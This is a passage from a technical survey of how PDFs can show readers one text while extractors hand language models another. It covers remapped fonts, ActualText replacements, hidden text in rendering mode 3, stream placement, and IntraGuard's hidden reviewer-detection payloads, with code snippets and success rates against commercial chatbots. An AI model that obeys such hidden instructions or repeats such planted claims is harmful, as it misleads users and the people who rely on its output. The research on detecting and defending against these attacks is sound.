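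| Mode 7 (EG11) | `Tr`, and whether later commands paint through the letters | Photographs inside large letters |
| Near-zero font size (EG07), including phantom tokens | Effective size, from `Tf`, `Tz`, `Tm` and `cm` | Small print, and normal text whose size is in the matrix |
| Flattened text matrix (EG12) | Height in the text rendering matrix | Rotated, slanted or resized text |
| Extreme horizontal scaling (EG13) | The percentage before `Tz` | Narrowing a line slightly to fit a column |
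| Off-page position (EG06) | Final coordinates compared with `CropBox` and `MediaBox` | Cropped pages and printers' marks |
| Clipping (EG09) | Text position compared with the clipping paths in force | Photographs with the background removed |
| Covering (EG10) | Drawing order, overlap and opacity | Images and panels placed over other artwork |
| Switched-off layer (EG14) | The layer's visibility setting | Alternative versions of a plan or map |

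## Visible text that extracts as different words

An extractor can return the wrong words even when all the text on the page is visible, at a normal size and in a readable colour. It may identify some letters differently than the viewer does, accept a replacement for them or return them in another order. Fourteen of the 25 extraction gaps in Liu and Ming's catalogue work in one of these ways.

### A changed ToUnicode map

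To identify a character, an extractor should first check the font's ToUnicode map, which a viewer doesn't use for drawing. In Liu and Ming's example, the font draws an R for code 0x52 (`0x` marks a hexadecimal number), and the map originally assigns this code to U+0052, the Unicode value for R. If someone changes that entry to U+0041, the viewer still draws an R but the extractor returns an A.

The change affects every R in that font, so RIVER on the page extracts as AIVEA. To alter only one word, a program has to set that word in its own font. The replacement can be longer than the original because the map can assign several characters to one code, as it does for joined letters.

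To find a wrong entry in the map, a checker has to look at the shape that the font draws for that code. The map alone isn't enough, because the two numbers in a correct entry can differ. In the custom font described earlier, the font draws an H for code 1, so the entry that assigns code 1 to U+0048 is correct.

### Fonts that draw the wrong letters

Altering the glyphs while leaving the map correct can create the same mismatch. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a font that draws the letters of *model* as h, u, m, a and n, so a person reads *human* but an extractor returns *model*.

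In TrueType, a common font format, a table groups consecutive codes into ranges and gives each range an offset. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, give the rule for finding a glyph as

glyph number = offset + code

Adding an offset of 0xFFE4 to code 0x21, the exclamation mark, gives glyph 5, because the sum wraps around to zero at 65,536. With a different offset, the same code draws a different shape.

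A font can draw only one shape for each code. If the extracted word is HIDDEN and the visible word is PUBLIC, the first D has to look like a B and the second like an L, so the program needs two fonts and has to switch between them mid-word. Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) had to solve this problem in *PDF Mirage*, and also had to match words of different lengths.

### PDF Mirage and later tests

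Markwood and colleagues presented their work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2017, before people were uploading PDFs to chatbots. They tested altered fonts, which they called masking fonts, on online services for reviewer assignment, plagiarism detection and web search. These services read the text in PDF files and avoided OCR because of its overhead, much as many ingestion stacks do now.

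For the first test, Markwood and colleagues reproduced the system that INFOCOM, an academic conference, used to assign papers to reviewers. The system compares the frequent words in a submitted paper with those in each reviewer's publications. They trained their copy on 2,094 papers by 114 reviewers from a security conference and tested it on 100 other papers. In a test paper, they replaced keywords with keywords from a chosen reviewer's work and used masking fonts to display the original words. The paper looked unchanged to a reader, but the replacements could steer the system towards that reviewer, so an author could collude with a reviewer. In another test, they matched a single paper to three reviewers.

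The second test used Turnitin, a plagiarism detector. Markwood and colleagues scrambled characters in the files of ten published papers and used a font that displayed them as readable text. The scrambled text matches nothing in Turnitin's database, but a similarity score of zero would look suspicious because all papers share some common phrases. The researchers therefore left part of each paper unscrambled, aiming for a score between 5% and 15%.

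The search engine test masked the whole text of five well-known papers as gibberish. This took about 84 fonts, one for each visible shape, so that any code could appear as any letter. All four search engines indexed the papers. The attack worked on Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo, although Yahoo!'s spam detection caught the files at first. It failed on Google, which later removed the files.

Xiong and colleagues have since used altered fonts to plant instructions telling language models to repeat a company slogan or a political view. In PDFs, the instructions succeeded in 70% of trials for slogans and 63% for political views, compared with 47% and 20% in web pages. Each rate depends on both whether the model received the words and whether it then acted on them. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how newer ones respond.

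Rao and colleagues wanted to catch peer reviewers who let a chatbot write their reviews. They made one paper with an altered font that displayed a planted instruction as a notice about the conference, and four chatbots consistently followed the instruction. They had no automated way to make such fonts, so they used Wingdings, a font of symbols, in their main tests. Wingdings text is much easier to notice than a sentence in ordinary letters because people can see it but can't read it. The benchmark *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) uses altered fonts again and can make an instruction look like a copyright notice.

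The most direct evidence about extraction comes from Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026), who tested remapped fonts on six AI platforms. Most platforms that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, while those that used OCR were robust to the remapping.

### Replacement text

ActualText can replace the extracted text of a chosen span without any change to its font. On the test page, a program could add it around the first word like this:

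```
/Span << /ActualText (HIDDEN) >> BDC
(Hello) Tj
EMC
```

`BDC` and `EMC` mark the start and end of the span. The viewer shows *Hello*, but an extractor that applies ActualText returns *HIDDEN* instead. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows SAFE and the extractor returns FRAUD.

The span that ActualText replaces can be long or a single character, such as one digit of a price. In one test document, the page shows a news story about a library that reopened after repairs, and ActualText supplies a different version of the story. Some extractors apply replacements only to whole spans. If a word's characters are replaced one by one, these extractors may return the original word, a partly changed word, or a word with stray spaces.

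Many extractors ignore ActualText. All six text-extraction pipelines in Liu and Ming's tests ignored it, but they all followed the changed ToUnicode map. An extractor that ignores ActualText also misses some visible text, such as the decorated first letter of a word when that letter is a drawing.

### Values next to the wrong labels

A file can also mislead an extractor when every character is correct, as with Liu and Ming's grid, where A B C D E F comes out as A C E B D F. The same thing can happen to a small table of charges:

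```
Deposit    100
Rent       900
Fee         40
```

If the stream draws the labels first and then the amounts, an extractor that follows the command order returns "Deposit Rent Fee 100 900 40". The word *Fee* comes directly before 100, which is the deposit, so a model asked for the fee may answer 100. It could also match the third label with the third amount and answer correctly, but the extracted text no longer has the rows that show which amount belongs to which label.

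Someone who chooses the drawing order deliberately can make the error harder to notice. If the stream draws *Deposit*, 900, *Rent*, 100, *Fee*, 40, the same extractor returns three neat pairs, and the first two are wrong. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (Creo, 2025) applied the idea to whole documents, scrambling the order of the characters without changing how the pages looked.

Sorting text by position would recover the rows of this table, but it would also mix text from adjacent newspaper columns, so it isn't a safe rule for every page. An odd text order isn't a sign of an attack either, since programs often write a page in whatever order is convenient.

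### Fonts with missing information

When a font has no ToUnicode map, extractors have to fall back on other data, and they don't all choose the same data. Liu and Ming tested this with a Type 3 font. Whoever makes such a font names each glyph's drawing program, and in this one the names don't match the shapes:

| Code | Glyph name | Shape on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0x41 | `C_glyph` | A |
| 0x42 | `A_glyph` | B |
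| 0x43 | `B_glyph` | C |

The page shows ABC. An extractor that infers letters from the glyph names returns CAB, but one that treats the raw codes as Unicode returns ABC, because 0x41, 0x42 and 0x43 happen to be the Unicode values of those letters.

Liu and Ming loaded the file with seven PDF loaders for LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. The loaders based on PDFium, PDFMiner and Unstructured returned ABC, and the one based on MuPDF returned CAB. The pypdf and Docling loaders returned the glyph names, and OpenDataLoader returned nothing. Two developers using LangChain can therefore give the same model different text from the same PDF.

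Composite fonts create more ways for visible text to extract as different words. They have two parts, a top-level font and a descendant font that contains the glyphs, and each part has entries that describe it. Viewers often draw the text correctly even when one of these entries is missing. In one of Liu and Ming's cases, the descendant lacks its `Type` entry, and some extractors then read the string two bytes at a time. The string AB, stored as the bytes 0x41 and 0x42, is then extracted as U+4142, a Chinese character.

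A file with these composite fonts is incomplete, unlike one with a changed ToUnicode map or a reordered page. The file's creator also has less control over the extracted text, which may contain a few stray characters rather than a believable false statement. Those characters are enough to corrupt a reference number or another short answer.

Liu and Ming found such cases by making small changes to PDF objects and comparing the results in several open-source programs. Of the 532 groups of variants they ran, 154 produced different pages or different text, including 72 that produced different text. Many of these 72 involved fonts. They then merged cases with the same cause and kept those where the page stayed stable and the extracted text reliably differed from it.

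Missing font information is common in harmless files, especially academic papers made with the typesetting system TeX. A scanner built by Liu and Ming raised a high-confidence font warning for 6.81% of 4,722 papers. Liu and Ming checked 30 of the warnings by hand and found only ordinary Type 3 fonts without a ToUnicode map. Blocking every file that triggers this warning would reject many legitimate papers.

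### Why a filter for invisible text doesn't help

A filter for invisible text checks for features such as rendering mode 3, zero opacity, tiny letters or positions outside the page. The altered R is black, 12 points high and in the middle of a line, so none of these checks catches it. The filter also couldn't safely delete the text, because the reader needs the word. In Liu and Ming's tests, OpenDataLoader, which filters hidden text, removed near-zero-size text but still returned the wrong letters from a changed ToUnicode map.

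A useful check has to compare the page with the extracted text. Liu, Lu and colleagues, who also wrote *PDF Mirage*, propose in their patent *Content masking attacks against information-based services* to draw each character from the embedded font, run OCR on it and compare the result with the character's code. This would catch the font that draws *model* as *human*. It would miss Liu and Ming's ToUnicode example, where the code is 0x52, the code for R, and the shape is also an R, but the extractor returns an A. To catch that, the check has to compare the shape with the extractor's output. Even then, it would miss the table of charges, where every letter and digit is correct.

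Counting the page's streams doesn't help either, because the font is a separate object from the page's drawing commands. Changing the font's map or glyphs leaves the `Contents` entry and the text commands unchanged. The map is itself a stream, but it belongs to the font, so it isn't one of the streams that draw the page.

A masking font can leave traces on the page if it has to turn particular words into others, because the program then writes new strings and may have to change fonts in the middle of a word. If each visible shape has its own font, the program has to change fonts at almost every letter.

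Inter-stream and intra-stream placement both describe text that someone adds to a page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's generator, for example, adds hidden text whichever kind of stream it uses. A changed font fits neither category, and reordering changes an existing stream without adding words.

| Cause of the difference | Where the change is | Effect on the page's text commands |
|---|---|---|
| Changed ToUnicode map (EG01) | In the font's map | None |
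| Altered glyphs | In the embedded font | None, unless the program also changes strings or switches fonts |
| ActualText (EG02, EG03) | Around the text, or in the document's structure tree | Markers around the text, if the page doesn't already have them |
| Command order (EG15–EG17) | In the content stream | The same text in a different order |
| Type 3 glyph names (EG18, EG24) | In the font's encoding and glyph names | None |
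| Incomplete composite fonts (EG19–EG23, EG25) | In the font objects | None |

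## New stream or existing stream: where the hidden text is placed

To add the word *HIDDEN* to the PDFium test page, a program has to put it in a stream object, either a new one or the one that already draws *Hello* and *World*. Ma and colleagues call hidden text in a new stream *inter-stream* and hidden text in an existing stream *intra-stream*. The terms describe only where the text is, and nearly all the ways of concealing text described earlier work in either place.

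### The same word stored both ways

The original page object has the entry `/Contents 4 0 R`, and object 4 contains two text objects, one for each visible word. With inter-stream placement, object 4 stays as it is. The program writes a new stream, here object 9, and turns the page's entry into an array:

```
/Contents [4 0 R 9 0 R]

9 0 obj
<< /Length 49 >>
stream
BT
/F1 12 Tf
3 Tr
1 0 0 1 20 30 Tm
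(HIDDEN) Tj
ET
endstream
endobj
```

`Length` is the number of bytes between `stream` and `endstream`. The program also has to add object 9 to the cross-reference table. It has to check the `Size` entry in the trailer as well, because under the PDF Association's corrections a PDF reader ignores any object numbered higher than `Size`.

With intra-stream placement, the page's entry is still `/Contents 4 0 R`, but object 4 now contains three text objects:

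```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
1 0 0 1 20 50 Tm
(Hello) Tj
ET
q
BT
/F1 12 Tf
3 Tr
1 0 0 1 20 30 Tm
(HIDDEN) Tj
ET
Q
BT
/F1 12 Tf
1 0 0 1 50 50 Tm
(World) Tj
ET
```

The uncompressed stream is 54 bytes longer than before. The text rendering mode stays in force after `ET`, so *World* would also be invisible without `q` and `Q`.

Object 9 doesn't need them, because no commands follow it. But it inherits whatever settings are in effect when object 4 ends. If object 4 ended with the coordinate system at half scale, *HIDDEN* would be at (10, 15) instead of (20, 30), and half the intended size.

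### Why the reader and the model notice little difference

A person who opens either version sees *Hello World*. An ordinary extractor returns *HIDDEN* from both, because viewers and extractors join a page's streams before interpreting the commands.

LibPDF, the PDF library of the open-source operating system SerenityOS, follows this rule literally. In its source code, Olsson (2021) quotes the rule in a comment above a function that returns the page's contents as one block of bytes. Another comment deals with a stream that ends in `Q` when the next one starts with `q`. A program that joined these streams without a space would get `Qq`, which isn't an operator. An added stream can therefore break a page in a viewer with this bug.

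The documentation page *Content streams* describes the same behaviour in pikepdf, the Python library for editing PDFs that Ma and colleagues used to build their tool.

The order of the extracted words can differ between the two versions. An extractor that follows the order of the commands returns *Hello World HIDDEN* from the two-stream version and *Hello HIDDEN World* from the one-stream version. An extractor that sorts text by position returns the same string from both, because *HIDDEN* has the same coordinates in each.

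Even the word order doesn't always differ between the two placements. A program could put the hidden word first by listing the new stream before the old one. It could also put the hidden word in the middle by splitting object 4 between *Hello* and *World* and listing the new stream between the halves. In both cases, the hidden word would still be in its own stream.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian write that an attacker only has to place instructions in a representation that the system consumes and the user doesn't inspect. Both versions of the test page meet that description.

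### Why it matters to someone who inspects the file

Someone who lists the file's objects, instead of looking at the page or the extracted text, can see the difference at once because one version has an extra entry in `Contents`. They can delete that entry, `9 0 R`, without understanding any drawing commands, and the original stream stays as its author's software wrote it.

To remove the word from object 4, a program has to decompress the stream, find the right text object among the others, delete it and write the stream back. pikepdf's documentation warns against using its parser for this, because parsing loses some subtleties of the original. The library has a separate editing tool that processes every token, including comments and different kinds of whitespace.

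The parser's output can also mislead someone who only wants to inspect the file. It lists the instructions from the combined stream without the boundaries between the original streams, so a checker that starts from this list can't tell whether *HIDDEN* came from object 4 or object 9. The checker has to read the `Contents` entry first.

If the program saved the file by appending its changes to the end, the old version of object 4 is still there, and an inspector can compare it with the new one. If the program rewrote the whole file, the old version is usually gone. According to Ma and colleagues, pikepdf keeps only the objects reachable from the catalog.

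pikepdf also recompresses the streams, which makes file size a poor clue. Papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy became 0.16 to 0.25 MB *smaller* on average after Ma and colleagues had added hidden text to them.

### Metadata and other places

A PDF can also hold text outside its page descriptions. The trailer points to the document information dictionary, which has entries such as the title and author. The catalog can point to a separate block, in a format called XMP, that holds similar details. Words in this *metadata* don't need to be hidden because a viewer doesn't draw them on the page. However, an extractor that reads only page text won't return them, and hidden instructions in metadata never worked on any chatbot in Ma and colleagues' tests.

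Comments in a content stream fail for a similar reason. Programs skip whatever follows a `%` sign on a line, so a comment containing *HIDDEN* would reach neither the page nor the extracted text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian mention earlier work on HTML comments, which also don't appear on the displayed page but can remain in the raw text that a model receives.

Some page text fits neither of Ma and colleagues' categories neatly. A page can draw a *form XObject*, a self-contained piece of artwork such as a logo, with a short command like `/Fm0 Do`. The artwork has its own stream object and may include text. If someone put *HIDDEN* in a new form XObject, the word would be in a new stream, but `Contents` would still list only the original stream, with the drawing command added to it. An annotation, such as a comment box, can also have an appearance stream that `Contents` doesn't list. Anyone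 counting a page's streams has to decide whether to include these.

### What IntraGuard is for

Ma and colleagues needed the distinction for their work on peer reviewers who upload a manuscript to a chatbot and submit its answer as their own review. *IntraGuard*, which they are due to present at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in November 2026, adds hidden text to manuscripts to stop or catch these reviewers. The conference or journal committee adds the text before it sends the papers out, as the machine learning conference ICML did in 2026 with a different tool. The technique is indirect prompt injection, used here to protect the review process.

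The committee can use an *explicit* payload, which is meant to make the chatbot refuse or print a warning. It can also use an *implicit* payload, which is meant to get the chatbot to include certain ordinary phrases that the committee later looks for in the review. In most of their tests, Ma and colleagues used "In summary" and "Specifically". They found both in 0.05% of 90,034 reviews from another machine learning conference, ICLR 2026, or about 45 reviews. A committee would not want to accuse 45 people on that basis. With longer phrases, the share fell to 0.00%.

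Ma and colleagues state the goal as two conditions. If d is a manuscript and Ψ(d) is the version with hidden text, then

g(Ψ(d), p) ∈ R† for every chatbot g and every prompt p

H(Ψ(d)) ≡ H(d)

R† is the set of answers that the committee wants, such as refusals, and H is the experience of a person reading the paper. The tool aims to meet the first condition but does not always succeed, with average success rates of 31% to 84%. To test the second, Ma and colleagues compared screenshots of the original and altered papers in six PDF readers and browsers. Every comparison had a similarity score of 1.00, which means the images were identical.

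The committee is at a disadvantage compared with an author because it receives a finished PDF and has to add the text afterwards. Existing tools for this typically append a new stream. They also tend to repeat one sentence, so anyone who finds one copy can search for the others. IntraGuard changes both practices.

To vary the wording, Ma and colleagues wrote 12 payloads by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write six paraphrases of each, for a total of 84. Each paraphrase had to keep the meaning of the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The vocabulary had to differ by a set amount, which they measured with the Jaccard index:

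overlap = words in both texts / words in either text

They asked for overlaps ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. A search for the exact text of one payload would miss its paraphrases.

### How many streams a page usually has

An added stream stands out only if the inspector knows how many streams to expect. Ma and colleagues call the usual relationship between pages and stream objects in one venue's papers a *stream fingerprint*. They examined 120 papers, ten from each of 12 conferences and journals.

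Papers from eight of the venues had exactly one stream on every page. These were CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS, NeurIPS, ICLR, *Nature Biotechnology*, *Advanced Materials* and *Psychological Review*. In *Nature* and *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, some papers followed the same pattern, while others had eight streams on the first page and one on each later page. Ma and colleagues explain that some templates store parts of the first page separately, such as the title, authors, header and footer. They put the mixture within one venue down to authors using different LaTeX packages. (LaTeX is a typesetting system common in the sciences.)

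Some papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had additional streams that their authors did not add. IEEE Xplore, the publisher's online library, stamps each paper with a watermark when someone downloads it, giving the licensed institution, date and time. A second stream on a page might therefore deserve a closer look in a CCS paper, but may be the download watermark in a paper from IEEE Xplore.

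Ma and colleagues don't describe the pattern for the remaining venue, ICML, in their text. A larger limitation is that only the ICLR files were the versions submitted for review. For the other venues, they used published papers from 2024 and 2025 because the submissions aren't public. A publisher may typeset a paper again before publication, so the first page of a *Nature* article could have eight streams even if the manuscript had one. This can matter a lot, as with the IEEE watermarks, which are absent during peer review.

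### Visual Deception, MicroPixel and Layer Cake

IntraGuard adds text in three ways. All three merge each page's streams into one, use the `q` and `Q` operators to find points where new commands can safely go, and insert the new text objects at random among those points. They differ in how they hide the text, and each leaves a different trace.

*Visual Deception* uses text that everyone can see. The committee chooses part of the official template, such as the header with the name of the conference, and attaches the payload to it as ActualText. The program writes the payload in a hexadecimal form that uses two bytes for each letter, so *HIDDEN* would become

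```
<FEFF00480049004400440045004E>
```

`FEFF` identifies the encoding, and `0048` is the H. A search of the decompressed stream for the plain letters would miss the text. The standard permits this form for any ActualText, so the encoding isn't suspicious in itself. The position is easier to spot because the altered text is in the same place on every page. A person can also select the header and delete it in a PDF editor.

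*MicroPixel* draws a single space in very small type and attaches the payload to it as ActualText. A space has no ink, so it is invisible at any size, but the small type makes it harder to select by accident. In Helvetica, a space at size 1 is 0.28 points wide. The program puts these spaces at random positions, so they don't line up from page to page as the headers do. Their type size reveals them if the rest of the paper has normal sizes. The length of the replacement text might also reveal them, since an ordinary ActualText entry for one character is rarely a whole sentence.

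Both methods depend on an extractor that applies ActualText. Some extractors in Liu and Ming's tests ignored it, and these would return only the visible header or a space. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that ActualText's precedence in the PDF specification effectively forces parsers to return the payload. But they got results from both methods on commercial chatbots, so at least some of those services probably apply ActualText.

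*Layer Cake* stores the payload without ActualText, as an ordinary string in text rendering mode 3, using the page's most common font and size. Each piece starts exactly where a visible line starts, so a person can't select it separately with the cursor.

To find suitable lines, the program tracks the font, size and position through the page's commands and estimates the width of each visible string. It keeps strings whose width is within 5% of a full line. In a two-column CCS paper, where Ma and colleagues set the line width at 220 points, those are strings between 209 and 231 points wide. This excludes headings and the short last lines of paragraphs. A payload beneath a narrow string would have to wrap many times, and an extractor might then return it in fragments.

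The program simplifies the estimate by multiplying the font size by the larger of the first and fourth numbers in the text matrix, ignoring their signs. Both numbers are 0 for the vertical chart label described earlier, so the program calculates a width of zero and skips the label. This does no harm because the label is a poor place for a payload. The program also ignores `cm`, so it would calculate twice the actual width for every line on a page that draws its text at half scale.

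Layer Cake leaves two traces, neither of which depends on the number of streams. First, its mode 3 strings are easy to list, and in a paper that began as digital text they can't have come from OCR. Second, it places two strings at the same point, which occasionally scrambles text that a reader copies.

### Comparison with four earlier methods

Ma and colleagues compare their methods with four others that people had used to put instructions in PDFs:

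- *IMPDF*, which Kai Greshake published in 2023 for résumés, puts five overlapping copies of the payload on the first page, in tiny type with zero opacity.
- *Suffix* puts the payload at the bottom of the last page, in type as large as the main text but with zero opacity. (It isn't related to the short hidden suffixes in Liu and Ming's tests.) Ma and colleagues based it on Rao and colleagues, who had used white text.
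- *OffPage* writes normal text at the coordinates (−5000, −5000), which is about 1.8 metres to the left of the page's origin and the same distance below it.
- *MetaInjection* puts the payload in the document's metadata.

| Method | Where the text is | Streams per page | Concealment | Removable by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPDF | New stream | Increased | Zero opacity, tiny type | Yes |
| Suffix | New stream | Increased | Zero opacity | Yes |
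| OffPage | New stream | Increased | Position outside the page | No |
| MetaInjection | Metadata | Unchanged | Not part of any page | No |
| Visual Deception | Existing stream | One | ActualText on a visible header or footer | Yes |
| MicroPixel | Existing stream | One | ActualText on a tiny space | Partly |
| Layer Cake | Existing stream | One | Rendering mode 3, beneath visible lines | No |

The last column is Ma and colleagues' judgement of whether a person could remove the text with the editing tools of a PDF reader. It doesn't follow the placement. Visual Deception is in the existing stream but easy to delete, while OffPage is in a new stream but out of reach of the cursor. What matters is whether a person can find and select the text. (The entry for MetaInjection is debatable, since many PDF editors let people change the title and other properties.)

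The comparison also can't show how much placement affects a chatbot. Layer Cake was the most successful method on average, but it differs from IMPDF in more than placement. It also hides the text differently and adds it throughout the paper instead of only on the first page. In further tests, Ma and colleagues varied the number of hidden text objects, the wording and the marker phrases. They didn't try Layer Cake's text in a new stream, which would have isolated the effect of placement.

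Where an earlier method failed completely on a chatbot, they usually attribute the failure to how the text was hidden. They conclude that the chatbots Kimi and Doubao remove text with zero opacity, and that Qwen Chat ignores text outside the page. A payload hidden the same way would presumably fail on the same service even if it were placed in an existing stream.

### Limits of the distinction

IntraGuard merges the streams on each page into one, so a first page that had eight streams has one afterwards. Someone with the original file would notice the change immediately, but someone who knows only the venue probably wouldn't, because *Nature* and the IEEE journal also publish papers with one stream on the first page.

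Merging can also turn inter-stream text into intra-stream text. Suppose someone adds *HIDDEN* to the test page in a separate stream, object 9, and a colleague later opens the file in a program that merges streams when it saves. The word is now in the same stream as *Hello* and *World*, and an inspector who receives this copy can't tell from the stream count that it was added later. The count can therefore reveal some added text, but finding only one stream per page doesn't rule it out.

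The most common way to hide text may not involve a PDF tool. An author can type a sentence in white in a word processor or a LaTeX file and then export the document. The exporting program handles the sentence like any other text on the page. If it writes one stream per page and doesn't put the sentence in something like a form XObject, the sentence goes in the page's stream. This is intra-stream placement, and it doesn't require the author to know anything about streams.

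Ma and colleagues' survey makes this likely for many papers. The ICLR files are the best evidence because they are the submitted versions. The survey doesn't show whether it is true of a particular program, such as Microsoft Word or pdfTeX, which turns LaTeX files into PDFs, because it grouped the papers by venue, not by the software that made them. Anyone can check a program by exporting a page with one white word and looking at the page's `Contents` entry.

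## How much hidden text parsers and AI services take in

Whether white text reaches a language model depends on the software that reads the upload. In Keuper's 2025 test of black, white and tiny type, described earlier for Mistral OCR, the open-source extractor PyMuPDF returned all three versions. ChatGPT and Gemini don't show the text they extract, so Keuper uploaded the file to each and asked a question about its content. ChatGPT had received all three versions, but Gemini had received only the black one, which suggested that Gemini worked from page images.

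An informal 2026 test by OneOffTech covered about ten parsers and more ways of hiding text. Most open-source libraries returned the invisible text. Some cloud parsers didn't, probably because they turn the page into an image and run OCR on it. OneOffTech used a single PDF with default settings, so another file could give different results.

### How 532 groups of files became 25 gaps

Liu and Ming made a much larger set of measurements in 2026. To avoid testing only known tricks, they started from the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables that lists PDF's objects, entries and permitted values. A language model went through the tables and suggested where two programs might behave differently, for example when an entry is missing. It had to quote the table cell behind each suggestion, and Liu and Ming treated the suggestions only as hypotheses.

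These suggestions led to the 532 groups of test files mentioned earlier, 72 of which produced different text. Liu and Ming reduced those 72 to 25 gaps by merging duplicates and keeping only cases where one main feature of the file explained the difference. They don't claim the list is complete, so a program that handles all 25 correctly could still fail on another.

The parser tests used 25 one-page files, each with one gap and a unique marker string. The language model tests used 36 realistic documents, each with a false claim or a false answer. Eleven of the gaps each appear in two of these documents, once in an article to summarise and once in a document with a question to answer.

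### What 16 PDF programs returned

Ten of the programs can both display a page and extract its text. Liu and Ming compared the text each of these programs extracted with the page it displayed, so a mismatch can't be due to their choice of viewer. The other six supply text to other software, so Liu and Ming checked whether their output contained the marker or the expected wrong characters.

| Displays and extracts | Gaps out of 25 | Supplies text | Gaps out of 25 |
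|---|---|---|---|
| PDFium | 22 | pypdf | 20 |
| MuPDF | 19 | Docling | 18 |
| PDF Expert | 19 | PDFMiner | 17 |
| PDFBox | 18 | Unstructured | 17 |
| Poppler | 17 | OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| Foxit | 16 | LlamaParse | 10 |
| PDF.js | 15 | | |
| Xpdf | 12 | | |
| Ghostscript | 11 | | |
| Adobe Acrobat | 9 | | |

A low count doesn't always mean the program extracted the right text. Acrobat failed to export text from several of the files with incomplete fonts, and Liu and Ming counted these failures as errors, not gaps. A model that receives no text from a file isn't misled by it, but it can't answer questions about the document either.

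Whether the ten display programs returned hidden text depended heavily on how it was hidden. All ten returned text with zero opacity, near-zero size or extreme horizontal scaling, and nine returned white text and text in rendering mode 3. Six returned text on a switched-off layer, but only three returned off-page text. An extractor already works out where each word is, so it can drop off-page text with little extra work, but it would have to start tracking opacity just to filter out transparent text. Of the six text suppliers, pypdf and PDFMiner returned all eleven kinds of hidden text.

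### Seven commercial services

Liu and Ming sent the 36 documents to seven services through their developer interfaces (APIs). They used each company's most capable model that accepted PDF input in March 2026. In the prompts, they asked for a short summary or an answer and didn't mention hidden text.

They sent each document ten times and counted a gap as *exposed* if the model gave the false claim or answer at least once. A stricter threshold would have changed little, because 65 of the 69 exposed combinations of gap and service in the summary tests, and 96 of the 100 in the question tests, succeeded at least eight times out of ten.

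Ten calls are too few to measure the rate precisely. For a document that succeeds in all n calls, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion, is

n / (n + 1.96²) = 10 / (10 + 3.84) = 0.72

so the true rate could be as low as 72%.

To check that the models weren't producing these answers by chance, Liu and Ming removed the gap from each document and kept the visible page and the prompt. They ran each of these controls five times on every service:

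36 documents × 7 services × 5 runs = 1,260 runs

None produced the false claim or answer. If the runs were independent, the rate of accidental successes is below about 3/1,260, or 0.24%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, ten calls would produce at least one accidental success about 2% of the time, so chance can explain very few of the exposed gaps.

Every service exposed at least 12 gaps through its API. Liu and Ming repeated the tests by hand in the companies' web chats:

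| Model | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen-Long (API), Qwen 3.5 (web) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

An obscure font fault counts as much as white text in these totals, so they don't rank the services by risk. Gemini, accessed through its API, had the lowest total but exposed ten of the eleven hidden-text gaps. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 exposed all eleven. Kimi exposed 17 gaps overall but only seven of the hidden-text ones, because it filters some hidden paragraphs. Someone who mainly worries about white or transparent text might therefore prefer Kimi, despite its higher total.

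### The same model through different routes

The web results suggest that the choice of model matters less than the ingestion stack. Sonnet 4.6 exposed four more gaps in Anthropic's web chat than through the API, while GPT-5.4 exposed two fewer in ChatGPT. Liu and Ming found more evidence when they ran the same model through a different cloud provider. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's API but 17 through Microsoft's Azure, where it did not expose off-page text, near-zero type, the flattened text matrix or a two-column page with its text out of order. Sonnet 4.6, however, exposed 15 gaps through both Anthropic's API and Amazon Bedrock.

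The tests also compared different models from the same company. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability, but all three exposed the same 15 gaps, probably because one ingestion service prepares PDFs for all of them. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both exposed 21 gaps, and GPT-5.5 exposed 18. GPT-5.5 no longer exposed off-page text, near-zero type or the flattened matrix, which are also three of the four gaps that Azure closed. OpenAI more likely changed how it extracts text than made the model better at spotting false claims, because a better model would probably have rejected some of the white or transparent text too.

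At up to 80 pages, Gemini's web chat seemed to read page images and exposed none of the 25 gaps. At 120 pages, it apparently switched to text extraction and exposed 21, including all eleven hidden-text gaps. Gemini's API exposed nine fewer, so the web chat doesn't seem to fall back on the same text extraction as the API. Liu and Ming tested no lengths between 80 and 120 pages, so the exact switching point is unknown. They put the hidden text on the last page each time, so the service was still reading to the end of the document.

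Running a model on one's own computer doesn't remove the problem, because the desktop program still has to extract the text. Liu and Ming could read the text that two such programs, Ollama and LM Studio, gave to the model, so they didn't have to rely on the model's answers. Ollama passed on the wrong text for 16 gaps and LM Studio for 17. LM Studio also timed out on three of the files with incomplete fonts.

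Programs fail on different gaps, so the pattern of failures can help identify the extractor behind a service. A four-page test file was enough to tell all 16 PDF programs apart. On a commercial service, the pattern is only a clue, because other software may have changed the text. For example, Kimi's web chat displayed a log showing that it had used the PyPDF2 library, but its answer didn't match that library's output.

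GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the newest models in these tests. The three gaps that disappeared with GPT-5.5 show that a company's results can change from one version to the next, so the counts may not hold for current services.

### Hidden instructions on seven chatbot settings

Unlike Liu and Ming, who planted statements, Ma and colleagues tested instructions. From January to March 2026, they uploaded papers from their set of 120 to the public websites of five chatbots and asked for reviews. They tested two models each for ChatGPT and Qwen Chat, for a total of seven settings.

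An explicit payload succeeded if the chatbot didn't write a review, and an implicit one if the review contained all of the chosen phrases. The table gives the percentage of successes for each kind, explicit first:

| Chatbot and model | IMPDF | Suffix | OffPage | Visual Deception | MicroPixel | Layer Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3-Max | 70 / 48 | 5 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 33 | 4 / 8 | 100 / 98 |
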